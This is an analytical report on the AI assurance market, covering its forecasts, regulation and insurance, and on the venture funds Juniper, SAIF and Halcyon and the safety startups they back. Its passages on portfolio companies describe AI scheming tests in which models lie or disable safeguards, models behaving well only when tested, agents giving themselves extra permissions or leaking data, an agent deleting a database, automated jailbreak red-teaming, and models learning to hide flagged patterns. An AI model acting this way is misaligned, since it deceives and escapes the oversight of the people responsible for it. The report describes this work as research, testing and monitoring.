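Eric Ho, who later co-founded Goodfire, set out the basic case for a large market in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023). He expected spending on risk and compliance to rise with revenue from generative AI. Based on finance and cybersecurity, he guessed that this spending would be a "mid to high single digit" percentage of all AI spending. His case for a large market depends on AI use spreading and customers continuing to spend a steady share of their budgets on assurance.

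AI use has spread faster than some forecasters expected. In December 2025, Futurum Group's *AI Platforms Market $292B by 2030, Mapping Risks & Bull Market Scenarios* (2025) forecast a $292 billion market by 2030. Five months later, the firm's *AI Platforms Market Hits $109.9B, More Than Tripling by 2030* (2026) raised the forecast to $497 billion, and even its pessimistic case, $358 billion, was above the earlier central forecast. Part of the increase probably comes from counting more products. The December forecast implied sales of about $38 billion in 2025, but the May report put them at $110 billion, and demand alone is unlikely to explain such a large revision to a year that had nearly ended when the first forecast was published.

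The evidence for a steady share is weaker. Forrester's $15.8 billion would be 7% of spending on AI software, in the middle of Ho's range. Dell'Oro's forecast implies only about 2%, with nearly $8 billion of security spending against $400 billion of business spending on AI. Neither forecast covers everything Ho would include. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give the example of Brazil's national AI plan, which commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, with less than 0.5% of it going to oversight and governance.

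Even with the higher of Futurum's forecasts for spending on AI platforms, $497 billion, Ho's premise of a 7% share gives an assurance market of $35 billion, far below Juniper's figure of $276 billion. For assurance to reach $276 billion at that share, the world would have to spend about $3.9 trillion a year on AI. If it spent only $497 billion, more than half would have to go to assurance.

Some published estimates for 2030 run to trillions of dollars, but they can measure something different. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) quotes a McKinsey estimate of $5 trillion for commerce conducted through AI agents. Most of that money would presumably go to the goods and services the agents buy. The paper also cites conservative estimates of about $100 billion for the market in AI agents. Applying the same 7% to these totals would give very different figures for assurance.

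### Whether laws will require it

Regulation could raise that share by forcing companies to buy assurance they would otherwise do without. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways compare such regulation to national emissions standards, which brought large investments into British climate technology. They point to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest advanced models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, document serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

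Those duties, which took effect in August 2025, fall on very few companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that a basic independent audit of a leading AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the most demanding kind could cost several million dollars a year. If twenty developers each spent $5 million a year, the total would be $100 million, less than 0.05 per cent of Juniper's forecast. A developer's own staff can also do much of the work that Article 55 requires.

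A market of hundreds of billions would need laws that apply to the many businesses that use AI, and those laws have become less certain since 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. A company that expects a delay can put off buying the tools it would need to comply. In the US, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had cited that order, which included reporting requirements for developers, as an example of a mandatory standard.

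British policy has also relied on encouragement. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted a three-year plan for introducing compulsory standards. The law firm Burges Salmon, in its summary of DSIT's report, lists milder measures, including guidance for particular industries, a tool to help people agree on terminology and a consultation on AI management. None of these makes assurance compulsory, though they may make it easier to buy.

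AI can spread with very little assurance where nobody demands it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in ten years, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They conclude that auditors appear only where someone with influence requires an evaluation and pays for it, and that government AI safety institutes don't fill the gap because they study the most advanced models rather than systems already in use. Both authors write for the Eticas Foundation, whose sister company sells audits, so they have an interest in compulsory evaluation. Their count also leaves out any private audits that companies may have commissioned.

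The hopeful view has a historical precedent. Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit US securities laws of the 1930s with creating the modern financial audit industry almost from nothing. A serious AI accident could quickly lead to similar laws, and demand for AI assurance would then jump. But nobody can reliably predict when such an event would happen, and a fund with a ten-year life needs it to happen within that period.

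### Whether insurers will require it

Insurers could create demand for AI assurance without new legislation. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) uses cyber insurance as a model. Cyber insurers charge companies with weak security more, or refuse to cover them, which gives companies a financial reason to improve their security. AI insurers could put the same pressure on companies to pay for regular testing.

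The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company already sells an audit and an insurance policy together, according to *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. Its standard requires outside experts to check for fabricated answers at least every three months. That would give testers repeat business, whereas a company that needs a certificate only to win its first large customer might pay just once.

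*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also argues that insurance could improve the quality of testing. If a testing firm approves a product that later causes a disaster, it loses little beyond some of its reputation. An insurer has to pay the claim, so it has good reason to hire careful testers and drop careless ones. If customers trusted the results more, they might also pay more for them.

The market faces several obstacles. Tomei and colleagues point out that insurers struggle to assess opaque AI systems, and that courts have not settled who is liable for many kinds of harm. Businesses also build on the same few models, so a single fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. An insurer can absorb many separate losses far more easily than one that hits all its customers together.

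Suppliers can also reassure customers without an outside assessment. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers have offered unlimited compensation for certain losses to keep up their sales. Such a promise gives customers less reason to pay for their own tests, although it gives the provider more reason to pay for tests. In July 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* still described insurers' effect on the assurance market as a future development. Insurance is a plausible source of demand in the 2030s, but there is little sign that it will produce tens of billions of dollars in assurance sales by 2030.

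### Who will make the sales

Even a large market would help these funds only if independent startups won a good part of it, and those startups face strong competitors. AI developers and cloud companies can build safeguards into products that customers already use. For example, OpenAI gives software developers a free tool for detecting harmful text and images, and Amazon sells safety filters as part of Bedrock, its service for using AI models. A startup with a similar filter has to persuade customers to sign another contract and send their data to another company. The money AI developers spend on their own safety teams also doesn't go to startups.

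Established software companies are a second threat. According to Okoone, Gartner expects existing governance and data management platforms to add some AI protections, while specialist products cover other risks. Startups have been moving into tools that secure AI applications and control how employees use AI, but they have many competitors. Dell'Oro counted nearly 60 companies selling AI systems security. Its $8 billion forecast works out to average sales of about $130 million per company, though sales in technology markets are rarely spread evenly.

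Well-funded startups have also come from the security industry. Fortune (2026) reported that JetStream, which maps what a company's AI agents are doing, raised $34 million in a seed round led by Redpoint Ventures, a mainstream venture firm. The investors included the chief executive of CrowdStrike, one of the largest security companies. The round is good evidence that investors expect demand, but it also means that the small companies backed by safety funds have to compete with founders who already know the corporate buyers.

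Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways thought startups had the advantage over large firms such as Deloitte. Much of the work requires rare technical knowledge, often from universities, and they expected large firms to avoid research with uncertain rewards. But they reported that Deloitte had recently bought Gryphon Scientific, which tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. A large firm can let startups take the early risks and then buy one that succeeds.

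Shailendra Upadhyay of Gartner told SecurityBrief New Zealand that he expects larger cybersecurity companies to buy more AI security startups to broaden what they offer. These acquisitions could benefit venture funds, but a buyer will not pay much for a product it could build itself in six months.

Independent firms are safest where customers pay for independence. A developer can test its own model thoroughly, but an insurer or regulator has good reason to want someone else to confirm the results. Audits and certification therefore leave more room for outsiders than filters and monitoring do. However, they tend to need skilled people for each customer, so they expand more slowly than software. Large certifiers also already have the corporate clients, and one of them, DNV, has its own plan for investing in AI assurance.

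### How the forecast spread

Juniper had an interest in predicting a large market, because a fund that invests in AI assurance can raise money more easily if people expect the market to boom. The forecast may still be right, but readers need to know about this interest to judge it, and many would not have found out.

In July 2024, *Assuring growth* put the $276 billion figure on its first page and attributed it only to "new modelling". It names Juniper much later, in the frequently asked questions, and does not mention that Juniper is an investor. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways's summary of the briefing on their institute's website does not name Juniper. The full briefing warned that demand for some of the technologies was "presently weak", and asked the government for £50 million in prizes and similar payments to help create that demand.

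Catalyze Impact then used the forecast to recruit members for its investor network. In its announcement, Catalyze Impact told venture firms and wealthy individuals that the market was "projected to grow to $276 billion by 2030", but didn't cite a source or mention weak demand. Investors who later saw the same number in a think-tank briefing could easily have taken it for confirmation, although the announcement and the briefing both got it from a venture fund.

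Other writers lost track of the source in different ways. In October 2024, the audit firm BABL AI announced that it had been featured in a market report with the same title. The announcement, *BABL AI Featured in the 2024 AI Assurance Technology Market Report* (Werner, 2024), credited that report to the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body that studies threats to public information. Tomei and colleagues listed Juniper Ventures in their references, but their text presents the $276 billion simply as a projection of the need to reduce AI risk. By July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard were attributing the forecast to "one independent market study". None of these works added evidence for the number, so it remains one estimate, made by a firm that stood to gain from it.

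## How big the funds are and who backs them

Juniper Ventures is the only one of the three dedicated funds whose size is partly public. Its second fund had raised $5.3 million by November 2025, according to a notice filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Geoff Ralston declined to say how large SAIF is, and there is no public figure for Halcyon Ventures.

### Juniper Ventures

Juniper Ventures (2025) filed a Form D notice on 19 November 2025. The form names Griff Bohm and Nick Fitz, so it belongs to the AI fund rather than a namesake. Juniper was seeking $25 million, with a minimum of $100,000 per investor, and had secured $5.3 million since 24 October from ten investors, whom the form does not name.

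Juniper's fund relies on a legal exemption that limits a fund of this size to 100 investors. The first ten promised an average of $530,000 each. The other 90 would have to average about $219,000 for the fund to reach $25 million, so Juniper cannot fill it with people who invest only the minimum.

The $5.3 million is best treated as a minimum. The venture firm Slow Ventures filed notices for two new funds showing that it had raised nothing, but Fortune (2024) pointed out that this could leave out money investors had already promised. Juniper has also had a year to raise more. The certifier DNV announced a commitment of $2.5 million but did not say whether it was one of the first ten investors. If it was, it supplied almost half of the $5.3 million. If it joined later, the fund had reached at least $7.8 million.

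Less information is available about Juniper's other funds. The investment database Preqin lists three, two of them closed to new investors, but shows their sizes only to subscribers. Private Equity International's *Juniper Ventures overview* dates one closing to January 2026 but doesn't name the fund. It could be the first fund, from 2024, or another one. Form ADV filings sometimes show how much money an investment adviser manages, but the adviser number Altss gives for Juniper may belong to Juniper Networks' venture arm.

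Juniper has raised more for a single company than the November filing showed for its whole second fund. According to Newest Business' *Juniper Co-Invest*, Bohm and Fitz filed a notice in March 2026 for a separate partnership called "Axiom Series A", which had raised $10.3 million from four investors, with a minimum investment of $300,000. The name suggests that it buys shares in a company called Axiom at its Series A round. Unlike ordinary limited partners, these investors know which company they are investing in, and their money is not spread across a portfolio. Their $10.3 million should therefore not count towards the size of Fund II.

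Fitz's investor profile on NFX lists investments of $100,000 to $1.5 million, with a usual cheque of $500,000. If Fund II reaches $25 million and pays 2% a year in fees for ten years, it would have $20 million to invest, enough for forty cheques of the usual size, or twenty if it kept half for follow-on rounds. If it stopped at $5.3 million, it could write only eight. Since one or two companies usually determine a fund's result, a portfolio of eight depends much more on luck.

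At a 2% annual fee, a $5.3 million fund would pay its managers $106,000 a year, and a $25 million fund would pay $500,000. Preqin lists five decision makers at Juniper, including a part-time operations chief. A fee of $106,000 could not support all five, although Juniper's first fund presumably pays fees too.

Even $25 million is modest by industry standards. The law firm Cravath (2025) reports that US venture firms raised $27 billion across 238 funds in the first half of 2025, an average of about $113 million. Some very large funds raise that average, and small specialist funds are common. Leonis Capital, which backs AI startups of all kinds, closed its second fund at $25 million. Mythos Ventures raised $14 million for its first fund, and Lionheart Ventures raised $10 million for its second.

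### SAIF

At SAIF's launch, Ralston would not tell McKay how big the fund was, who had backed it or how many startups it would support. He described it only as "a small, focused effort". SAIF does not appear to have filed a Form D under its own name. It may have filed under another legal name, or it may not have needed to file if it raised money only from a few people close to its managers.

SAIF's investments give a rough minimum for the fund's size. SAIF initially invests $100,000 in each startup, according to *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*. In his later article, Ralston named three companies that SAIF had backed and mentioned others in four fields. If there were seven companies in total, SAIF had invested about $700,000, which a fund of almost any size could afford.

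SAIF probably has much less than $16 million to invest, because its support for founders is built around Ralston's weekly office hours. If it spent $16 million entirely on first cheques, it would back 160 startups, and meeting each of them for half an hour would take him 80 hours a week. He could reduce that load by staggering the investments over several years or by keeping some of the money to invest in the best companies later.

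### Halcyon Ventures

FINTRX, a database of investment firms, has an adviser record for Halcyon Ventures in Santa Monica. The record lists Michael McCormick as managing member but shows no assets. Halcyon does not appear to have filed a Form D, and its usual cheque size is not public.

Two larger figures could be mistaken for the size of the fund. The $50 million "Halcyon Fund II" listed by Founder Intelligence belongs to the sister organisation of an unrelated Halcyon in Washington, and its general partners are Dahna Goldstein and Katherine Goodall. McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that Halcyon had started 16 organisations and companies and helped them raise about $250 million in two years. That money went to the new organisations, and most of it may have come from other donors and investors.

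### What the backers want

DNV is the only named backer whose investment amount is known, and it wants more than a financial return. It already tests and certifies industrial equipment, and AI assurance would extend that business. DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance* describes using investment, research and partnerships to help shape the new industry. Through its stake in Juniper, DNV could learn early which techniques work and meet companies it might hire or buy. Bohm expects DNV's expertise and international reach to help Juniper's founders grow.

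Founders of a startup that competes with DNV may not want their plans to reach the large certifier through a shared investor. DNV might also certify a product made by one of Juniper's companies, and would then profit from the success of a product it was supposed to judge independently. The direct incentive would be small. If DNV held 10% of a $25 million fund that owned 5% of the company, its indirect interest would be about 0.5%. But customers buy a certificate because they trust the certifier, so DNV would need to disclose even a small interest.

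DNV also gains if businesses believe they need assurance. It says 95% of industrial AI pilots fail because companies can't trust them to scale safely, but cites no source for the number. The figure warrants as much caution as Juniper's market forecast.

Fifth Era is a fund of funds: it pools money and invests it in other funds. Its *Meet Our AI Partners* lists Halcyon and Lionheart among its first eight commitments to AI funds as of July 2026, without giving amounts. The list places Halcyon in London but names McCormick as the founder, so this is the same Halcyon. Fifth Era is seeking a return, so its money presumably went to Halcyon's venture fund and not to the nonprofit.

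Fifth Era offers its investors small stakes in hundreds of young AI companies. Most of the other funds on its list back ordinary AI businesses, and one of them, AIX Ventures, owns stakes in Anthropic and Perplexity. Fifth Era's commitment to Halcyon is weak evidence that an investor without a safety mission thinks the fund can make money, because a buyer of eight funds may just want to cover every part of the field. Fifth Era's investors could lose money if strict safety rules slowed the other companies down.

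Wealthy people who worry about AI probably supply some of the remaining money, though no public source names one as a backer of these three funds. Juniper's $100,000 minimum investment would suit them. Juniper raised its money under a rule that bars advertising to the general public, so Bohm and Fitz had to rely largely on people they could reach privately. Fitz's NFX profile lists him as a member of Founders Pledge, whose members promise to give part of the proceeds from their businesses to charity. People who make that pledge may accept a lower return.

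Limited partners who invest to reduce AI risk can have aims that clash with those of others in the same fund. Suppose a large software company offers a good price for a startup but plans to drop its safety product. These backers would want the general partner to oppose the sale, while a fund of funds would normally want it to go ahead.

Managers often invest some of their own money too, which gives them a reason to avoid bad investments as well as seek good ones. Ralston, an active personal investor, could perhaps have funded many of SAIF's investments himself, but there is no evidence that he did. Private Equity International lists Michael and Nick Ralston as partners, so family money is another possibility. A fund without outside investors could accept low returns for the sake of safety, but no outsider would be entitled to ask about its performance. Managers who personally own shares in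 a company can also face a conflict of interest if their fund later considers investing in it, because the investment would support the value of their own stake.

Donors to Halcyon's nonprofit also back its fund indirectly. McCormick compared the nonprofit to "the platform team to the VC fund", meaning the staff who help a fund's companies. It had spent two years getting to know AI laboratories, researchers, lawmakers and possible customers, and he said the fund benefited from those contacts. The donors have therefore helped pay for work that may earn private investors a profit. They do not automatically share in that profit, but they may think the arrangement worthwhile if it produces better safety companies.

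Limited partners have the most power when managers want to raise another fund, which can happen long before anyone knows how the previous fund performed. Juniper launched its first fund in 2024 and was taking money for its second by October 2025. Investors in the second fund must have relied mainly on the managers' reputation, the fund's purpose and the apparent value of the first fund's companies.

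### What SAIF's $100,000 buys

SAIF invests its $100,000 through a SAFE, a contract that converts into shares later, with a valuation cap of $10 million. It probably uses Y Combinator's current version, given Ralston's years there. In that version the cap is post-money, meaning it includes the money the company raises through SAFEs, so SAIF's stake would be $100,000 ÷ $10 million, or 1%.

Under an older kind of SAFE, the cap excludes that money. If the startup raised $2 million in total on the same terms, each stake would be calculated as a fraction of $12 million, and SAIF would get about 0.83%.

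Later funding rounds dilute SAIF's 1% stake. In Y Combinator's example of a Series A, new shares make up 39.4% of the company, which would reduce the stake to 0.61%. Another round in which new shares made up 20% would reduce it to 0.48%. About 0.5% is therefore a reasonable guess for a company that is sold after two further rounds, but too high for one that needs four or five.

With a 0.5% stake, SAIF gets its $100,000 back if the company sells for $20 million, ignoring any right to be paid before other shareholders. A $1 billion sale would pay $5 million, fifty times the investment. That would be two and a half times the size of a $2 million fund, but only a quarter of a $20 million fund.

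### How much the companies must be worth

For example, a hypothetical fund raises $20 million and has to return three times that, or $60 million. If it owns 0.5% of each company at the time of sale, the companies must sell for a combined $12 billion ($60 million ÷ 0.005).

| Stake at sale | Combined sale value needed | Paid to the fund by one $1 billion sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $12 billion | $5 million |
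| 1% | $6 billion | $10 million |
| 2.5% | $2.4 billion | $25 million |
| 5% | $1.2 billion | $50 million |
| 10% | $600 million | $100 million |

Buying larger stakes doesn't lower the average value the fund's companies must reach, because the fund can afford fewer of them. After $4 million in fees, it has $16 million to invest. At a $10 million valuation cap, it can buy 1% of 160 companies for $100,000 each or 5% of 32 companies for $500,000 each. If later rounds halve every stake, the fund makes the return it needs when the 160 companies are worth $12 billion in total, or the 32 companies $2.4 billion. Either way, the average is $75 million per company, including the failures.

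This average depends on the price of the shares, not the size of the cheque. The companies would have to average $37.5 million with a $5 million cap and $150 million with a $20 million cap. Dilution matters just as much. A fund can protect its percentage by investing again in later rounds, but at a higher price. It can also raise money separately for one company, as Juniper did for Axiom, but most of the profit on those shares goes to the people who supplied the money.

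Most startups never get near $75 million. If 60% of them return nothing, as in Shane's model portfolio, the others must average $187.5 million. Even if every company in either portfolio sold for $50 million, the fund would receive $40 million, $20 million short of its target.

If buyers pay five times a company's annual sales, the portfolio of small stakes would need companies with combined annual sales of $2.4 billion, about 31% of the market Gartner forecasts for securing AI in 2028. The portfolio of larger stakes would need $480 million, or about 6%. A fund that opened in 2024 or 2025 can hold its stakes into the 2030s, when the market may be much larger, and some of its companies will sell other things. Even so, the fund with small stakes would need either a huge market or unusual skill at picking successful companies.

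Such a fund has to choose companies that could plausibly become worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A company selling software that thousands of businesses might buy fits this requirement. A firm that tests models for a dozen AI laboratories usually does not, even if it is profitable and its tests are excellent, because it has few customers and grows slowly.

A fund can choose from more companies if its backers accept lower returns. If the limited partners in this example asked only for their $20 million back, the average company would have to sell for $25 million instead of $75 million, and some specialist testing firms would qualify for investment.

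## What kinds of companies the funds back

Public statements show that the three funds have invested in at least seven companies. Most protect businesses against failures and attacks they already face. Only Apollo Research works mainly on loss of control.

### Which investments are confirmed

Juniper's second fund started with Apollo Research, Alien Labs and Workshop Labs, according to DNV. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Juniper among the company's investors. On the MATS website, Juniper tells would-be founders that they will "join the likes of Goodfire, AIUC, and others", which strongly implies that it has also invested in AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

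Ralston has named AIUC, Lucid Computing and Chimera Cybersecurity as SAIF investments. Apollo Research (2026) lists SAIF and Juniper among its seed investors. Halcyon Ventures has one confirmed holding, Goodfire, which McCormick says the fund backed when the company was founded.

Investment directories offer longer lists, but they are unreliable. Superscout lists eight SAIF companies but omits three of the four confirmed ones. Another directory entry, *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, lists only one SAIF investment, Glacis, which Superscout does not mention. Superscout's list of twelve Juniper companies does include all five named above. The other seven are Andon Labs, FutureSearch, Gray Swan, Haize Labs, Lucid Computing, Musubi Labs and Softmax, and no fund or company page confirms that Juniper owns shares in them.

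Three of the seven confirmed companies have backing from more than one of the funds. Juniper and SAIF both backed Apollo and, it seems, AIUC, while Juniper and Halcyon both backed Goodfire. The overlap may be larger, since McCormick's career profile names Goodfire, Gray Swan, Softmax, Lucid, Haize Labs and Musubi, all of which are on Superscout's list for Juniper. Some of these may be his earlier investments, but if most are Halcyon's, a limited partner who invested in both funds to spread the risk would hold stakes in many of the same companies through both.

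### Looking inside models

Goodfire builds interpretability tools. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and its developers do not know what most of those numbers represent. Goodfire's software records the numbers while the model handles many examples, then looks for patterns that accompany a particular behaviour, such as inventing a fact. Engineers can use these patterns to correct the model during training, or to trigger a warning when a pattern appears in use. Goodfire trained one language model this way and halved the number of facts the model invented.

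Goodfire works closely with a small number of customers that build advanced or high-stakes systems, and names Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic among its partners. Some partners are more interested in science than in safety. For example, Goodfire and Prima Mente examined a model trained on chemical changes to DNA and found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, which could help patients but doesn't make any AI system safer.

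The work on invented facts is a harder case, because it makes a model both safer and more useful. A critic could object that reliable models sell better, so Goodfire may speed up the spread of systems that nobody fully understands. Training a model by correcting it whenever a warning pattern appears might also teach it to hide the pattern while keeping the fault, which would make the tool worse at finding real problems.

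A reasonable test for a safety product is whether it would still reduce risk if it did not improve the model's performance. Usefulness alone shouldn't exclude a product, since customers rarely pay for a safeguard that does nothing for them. Goodfire's monitors pass the test because a method that finds the pattern behind an invented fact might also find the pattern behind deliberate deception. Goodfire therefore counts as a safety company, although its scientific work does not pass the test.

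### Testing and monitoring

Haize Labs and Gray Swan, both unconfirmed holdings, attack AI models to find their weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. An automated attack starts with a task the model must refuse, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. One program writes thousands of requests meant to get around the safeguards, and another judges the answers. The software then varies the requests that came closest to succeeding and tries again. AI developers and firms that offer chatbots to the public pay for this testing, which mainly helps by making misuse harder.

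Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while appearing to do what people want. In a typical test, the model works in a simulated workplace where its assigned job conflicts with its supervisors' wishes, and Apollo checks whether it lies or switches off a safeguard. Apollo's customers are AI developers, and its tests are directly relevant to the risk of losing control of AI. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the organisation now prioritises studying how scheming might arise in future models, because tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do.

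Apollo also sells Watcher, a monitor for AI agents that write and run code. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, Watcher compares each action an agent proposes with the task an engineer gave it. If the agent tries to change a live system without being asked to, Watcher blocks the change and gives a reason. Later it reviews the whole session for signs that the agent gave itself extra permissions or sent data to the wrong place, and alerts the security team.

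### How Apollo Research became investable

Apollo Research started in 2023 as a nonprofit project under the legal umbrella of another charity, so it had no shares for a venture fund to buy. It was still inviting donations in December 2024 (*Apollo 18-Month Update*, 2024). In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

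Apollo's main reason was that demand for its research and tests was growing faster than it thought a nonprofit could handle. Its chief executive explains further in *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026). Until late 2024, failures such as scheming were mostly theoretical predictions. Researchers then began to see mild versions, and ordinary customers ran into related problems, such as when an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database. Hobbhahn also expected that safety researchers could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture investors would provide money faster than donors.

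Apollo's new legal form let it sell shares, and Watcher gave investors a reason to buy them. Only the few companies that build the most advanced models need tests for scheming, but any company that uses coding agents could buy a monitor. By November 2026, Watcher was checking trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) each month, according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*. That suggests heavy use, though the volume of text is a poor guide to revenue.

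Fifty Years led the seed round, and Juniper, SAIF and Macroscopic Ventures also invested. Donors had paid for much of the earlier research, so the new company hired a specialist firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property and bought it at that price. Otherwise private investors would have benefited from the donor-funded research without paying for it.

Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first to hold it. If the board grows to six, a second seat will have the same role. Either way, these directors have only a third of the votes, so the others can overrule them.

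Donors still pay for part of Apollo's research and its work on government policy. Hobbhahn thinks theoretical research and most policy work should stay outside companies, because this work has no obvious buyers and commercial pressure would push staff towards other work.

Commercial safety work helps with loss of control only if lessons from today's products apply to much more capable systems. Hobbhahn expects they will, partly because he thinks future systems will be built in broadly the same way and agents will still act through readable code. A monitor that catches an agent leaking a password could then be adapted to catch one that is scheming. He acknowledges that nobody has yet verified this in practice. If he is wrong, Watcher could succeed as a business but distract Apollo from its original purpose.

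Watcher also competes with AI developers' own tools. Anthropic's auto mode decides whether its coding agent may take the next action, and OpenAI has a monitoring system called Codex auto-review. Apollo tested both for weaknesses in 2026, so it has been helping to improve products that customers might use instead of Watcher. It is now moving towards longer evaluations inside AI companies. In a pilot at OpenAI that Apollo described in November 2026, six evaluators spent four months examining training, testing and the company's internal use of its models.

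### Insurance and standards for AI agents

AIUC certifies and insures AI agents. It sells mainly to AI startups whose corporate customers are nervous about what an agent might do, according to *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. The startup chooses an agent to certify under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, which has more than 50 requirements. AIUC then tries to make the agent leak data, invent facts or act without permission, while an outside auditor collects evidence about how the startup manages the agent. If the agent passes, it receives a certificate and the startup can buy insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that safer systems get better terms.

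ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to put one of these policies into effect. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. One of ElevenLabs' customers then obtained a certificate in four weeks for an agent that answers questions about property. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) gives two examples of losses that a policy could cover: a sales agent exposing personal information, and a financial assistant misquoting tax rules. Both are everyday failures, but Hobbhahn includes AIUC among companies whose work could also help with more advanced systems. An insurance payout would be little use after a catastrophe, so any benefit with those systems would have to come from the tests.

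Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. These roles make AIUC less independent than its chief executive, Rune Kvist, suggested when he told Goldman that independent bodies should test AI agents, just as they crash-test cars.

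AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on any agents they approved carelessly. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Insurance companies back its policies and may pay most of the claims.

Zeltser also points out that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, and that the startup decides which agent and which of its tools to submit. A buyer could see a genuine certificate and wrongly assume that it covers the version they plan to use. AIUC repeats its technical tests every three months, though, which helps to catch changes made after it issues the certificate.

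### Proving where AI runs and who is using it

Lucid Computing's technology lets an organisation prove where an AI computation took place. A bank might need this to show that customers' data never left the country. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more ambitious version, which Lucid is installing on two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each.

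A small added processor starts before the rest of the server and checks that nobody has altered the server's basic software. It also gives the server a digital identity, which an auditor can connect to a physical location. The main chips then produce signed evidence of which model they have loaded. Another device checks this evidence, power use and network activity against the jobs the operator declared, and issues a receipt. The receipt could show that a data centre only ran existing models and did not train new ones, without revealing the models or the customers' data.

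Governments could use such receipts to detect smuggled chips, which would reduce misuse, or to check that other countries were keeping an agreement to slow AI development, which could reduce the risk of loss of control. Lucid acknowledges that the second use is far off. Nobody has worked out how to extend the system from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and it cannot detect chips that their owner keeps secret. A government-funded institute will host the servers and plan attacks on them without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be published even if the system fails.

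Companies that need to prove how they use AI are more immediate potential customers for Lucid. Documentation that appears to belong to Lucid describes an "AI Passport", a certificate that lets users check that an application's safety measures are running. However, Lucid may have to compete with Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built its own location check.

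Private AI environments, such as those Workshop Labs builds, often rely on a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read. The processor proves which program is running there. The customer's device checks the proof and then sends encrypted data that only that program can unlock. This mainly helps prevent leaks. For example, a law firm could use AI on its clients' files without showing them to the AI provider.

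Alien Labs verifies the identity of people and AI agents. In a typical system, a person proves once that they are real and receives a digital credential, which websites can check later. An agent can carry a credential that links it to the person responsible for it. Banks, online marketplaces and social networks have good reason to pay for verification because fake accounts cost them money. These credentials mainly protect against misuse such as impersonation. They could also help trace a malfunctioning agent, but one trying to escape human control would have little reason to identify itself.

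### Cyber defence, news ratings and biology

Chimera Cybersecurity uses AI to protect small businesses from digital attacks. Such a system usually learns the normal activity on a company's computers, detects departures from it, and blocks anything that resembles an attack. Small businesses pay for this protection because they rarely have their own security staff.

The case for calling Chimera an AI safety company is that AI lets criminals attack many more businesses at little extra cost, and Chimera's customers may be among the first to suffer from that misuse. But they would need protection from hackers even without AI, and Chimera can grow by stopping attacks that don't involve AI. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?*, which Esben Kran of Juniper co-wrote, looks for companies whose profits are completely aligned with making AI safer. Chimera probably fails that test. It fits Ralston's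 wider definition, which includes security, but it is best described as a security company that also reduces one kind of AI misuse.

Halcyon may have made a similar investment. Tech.eu's *Investor profile* (2026) lists Halcyon Ventures as a backer of Asymmetric Security, a British cybersecurity company that raised €3.6 million in January 2026. StartupIntros records the same deal and names Ralston personally among the investors. Neither entry is enough to confirm that Halcyon invested.

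NewsGuard may not be a SAIF company. Its journalists score news websites against a fixed set of standards, such as whether they correct mistakes, and the company sells the scores to advertisers and technology companies. Superscout lists it under SAIF, and Ralston has said that the fund backs a company working on fact verification. But NewsGuard started in 2018, so it was probably too old for a fund that makes first investments in very young companies. Ralston has also made many personal investments, which a directory could easily confuse with the fund's.

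Whether a news-rating service counts as AI safety depends on who uses its ratings. AI developers can use them to stop chatbots from repeating claims from unreliable websites, an everyday AI failure, while advertisers use them to avoid placing ads beside false stories, which need not involve AI. A fund that counted the whole business as AI safety would be stretching the term.

Biological threats have a stronger claim, because AI could help someone create a dangerous pathogen. Ralston says that SAIF has invested in this field but does not name the company. Fundable's *Halcyon Futures* lists Red Queen Bio, which works on biological defences, as an investment by Halcyon, without specifying whether its nonprofit or its fund invested. One defensive product is an early-warning system that collects samples from places such as sewage works, reads the genetic material in them, and raises an alarm when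 an unfamiliar sequence becomes more common. Governments are the most likely buyers, because people benefit from the system whether or not they pay for it.

### Forecasting and negotiation tools

Ralston's list of products he wants to fund is broader still, including forecasting software and tools for negotiating treaties and trade deals. According to TechCrunch's *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund*, he was also interested in tools for business negotiations. He told TechCrunch that a startup's main objective had to be safe AI, "as I have (very broadly) defined it", and that he would not support fully autonomous weapons, for example.

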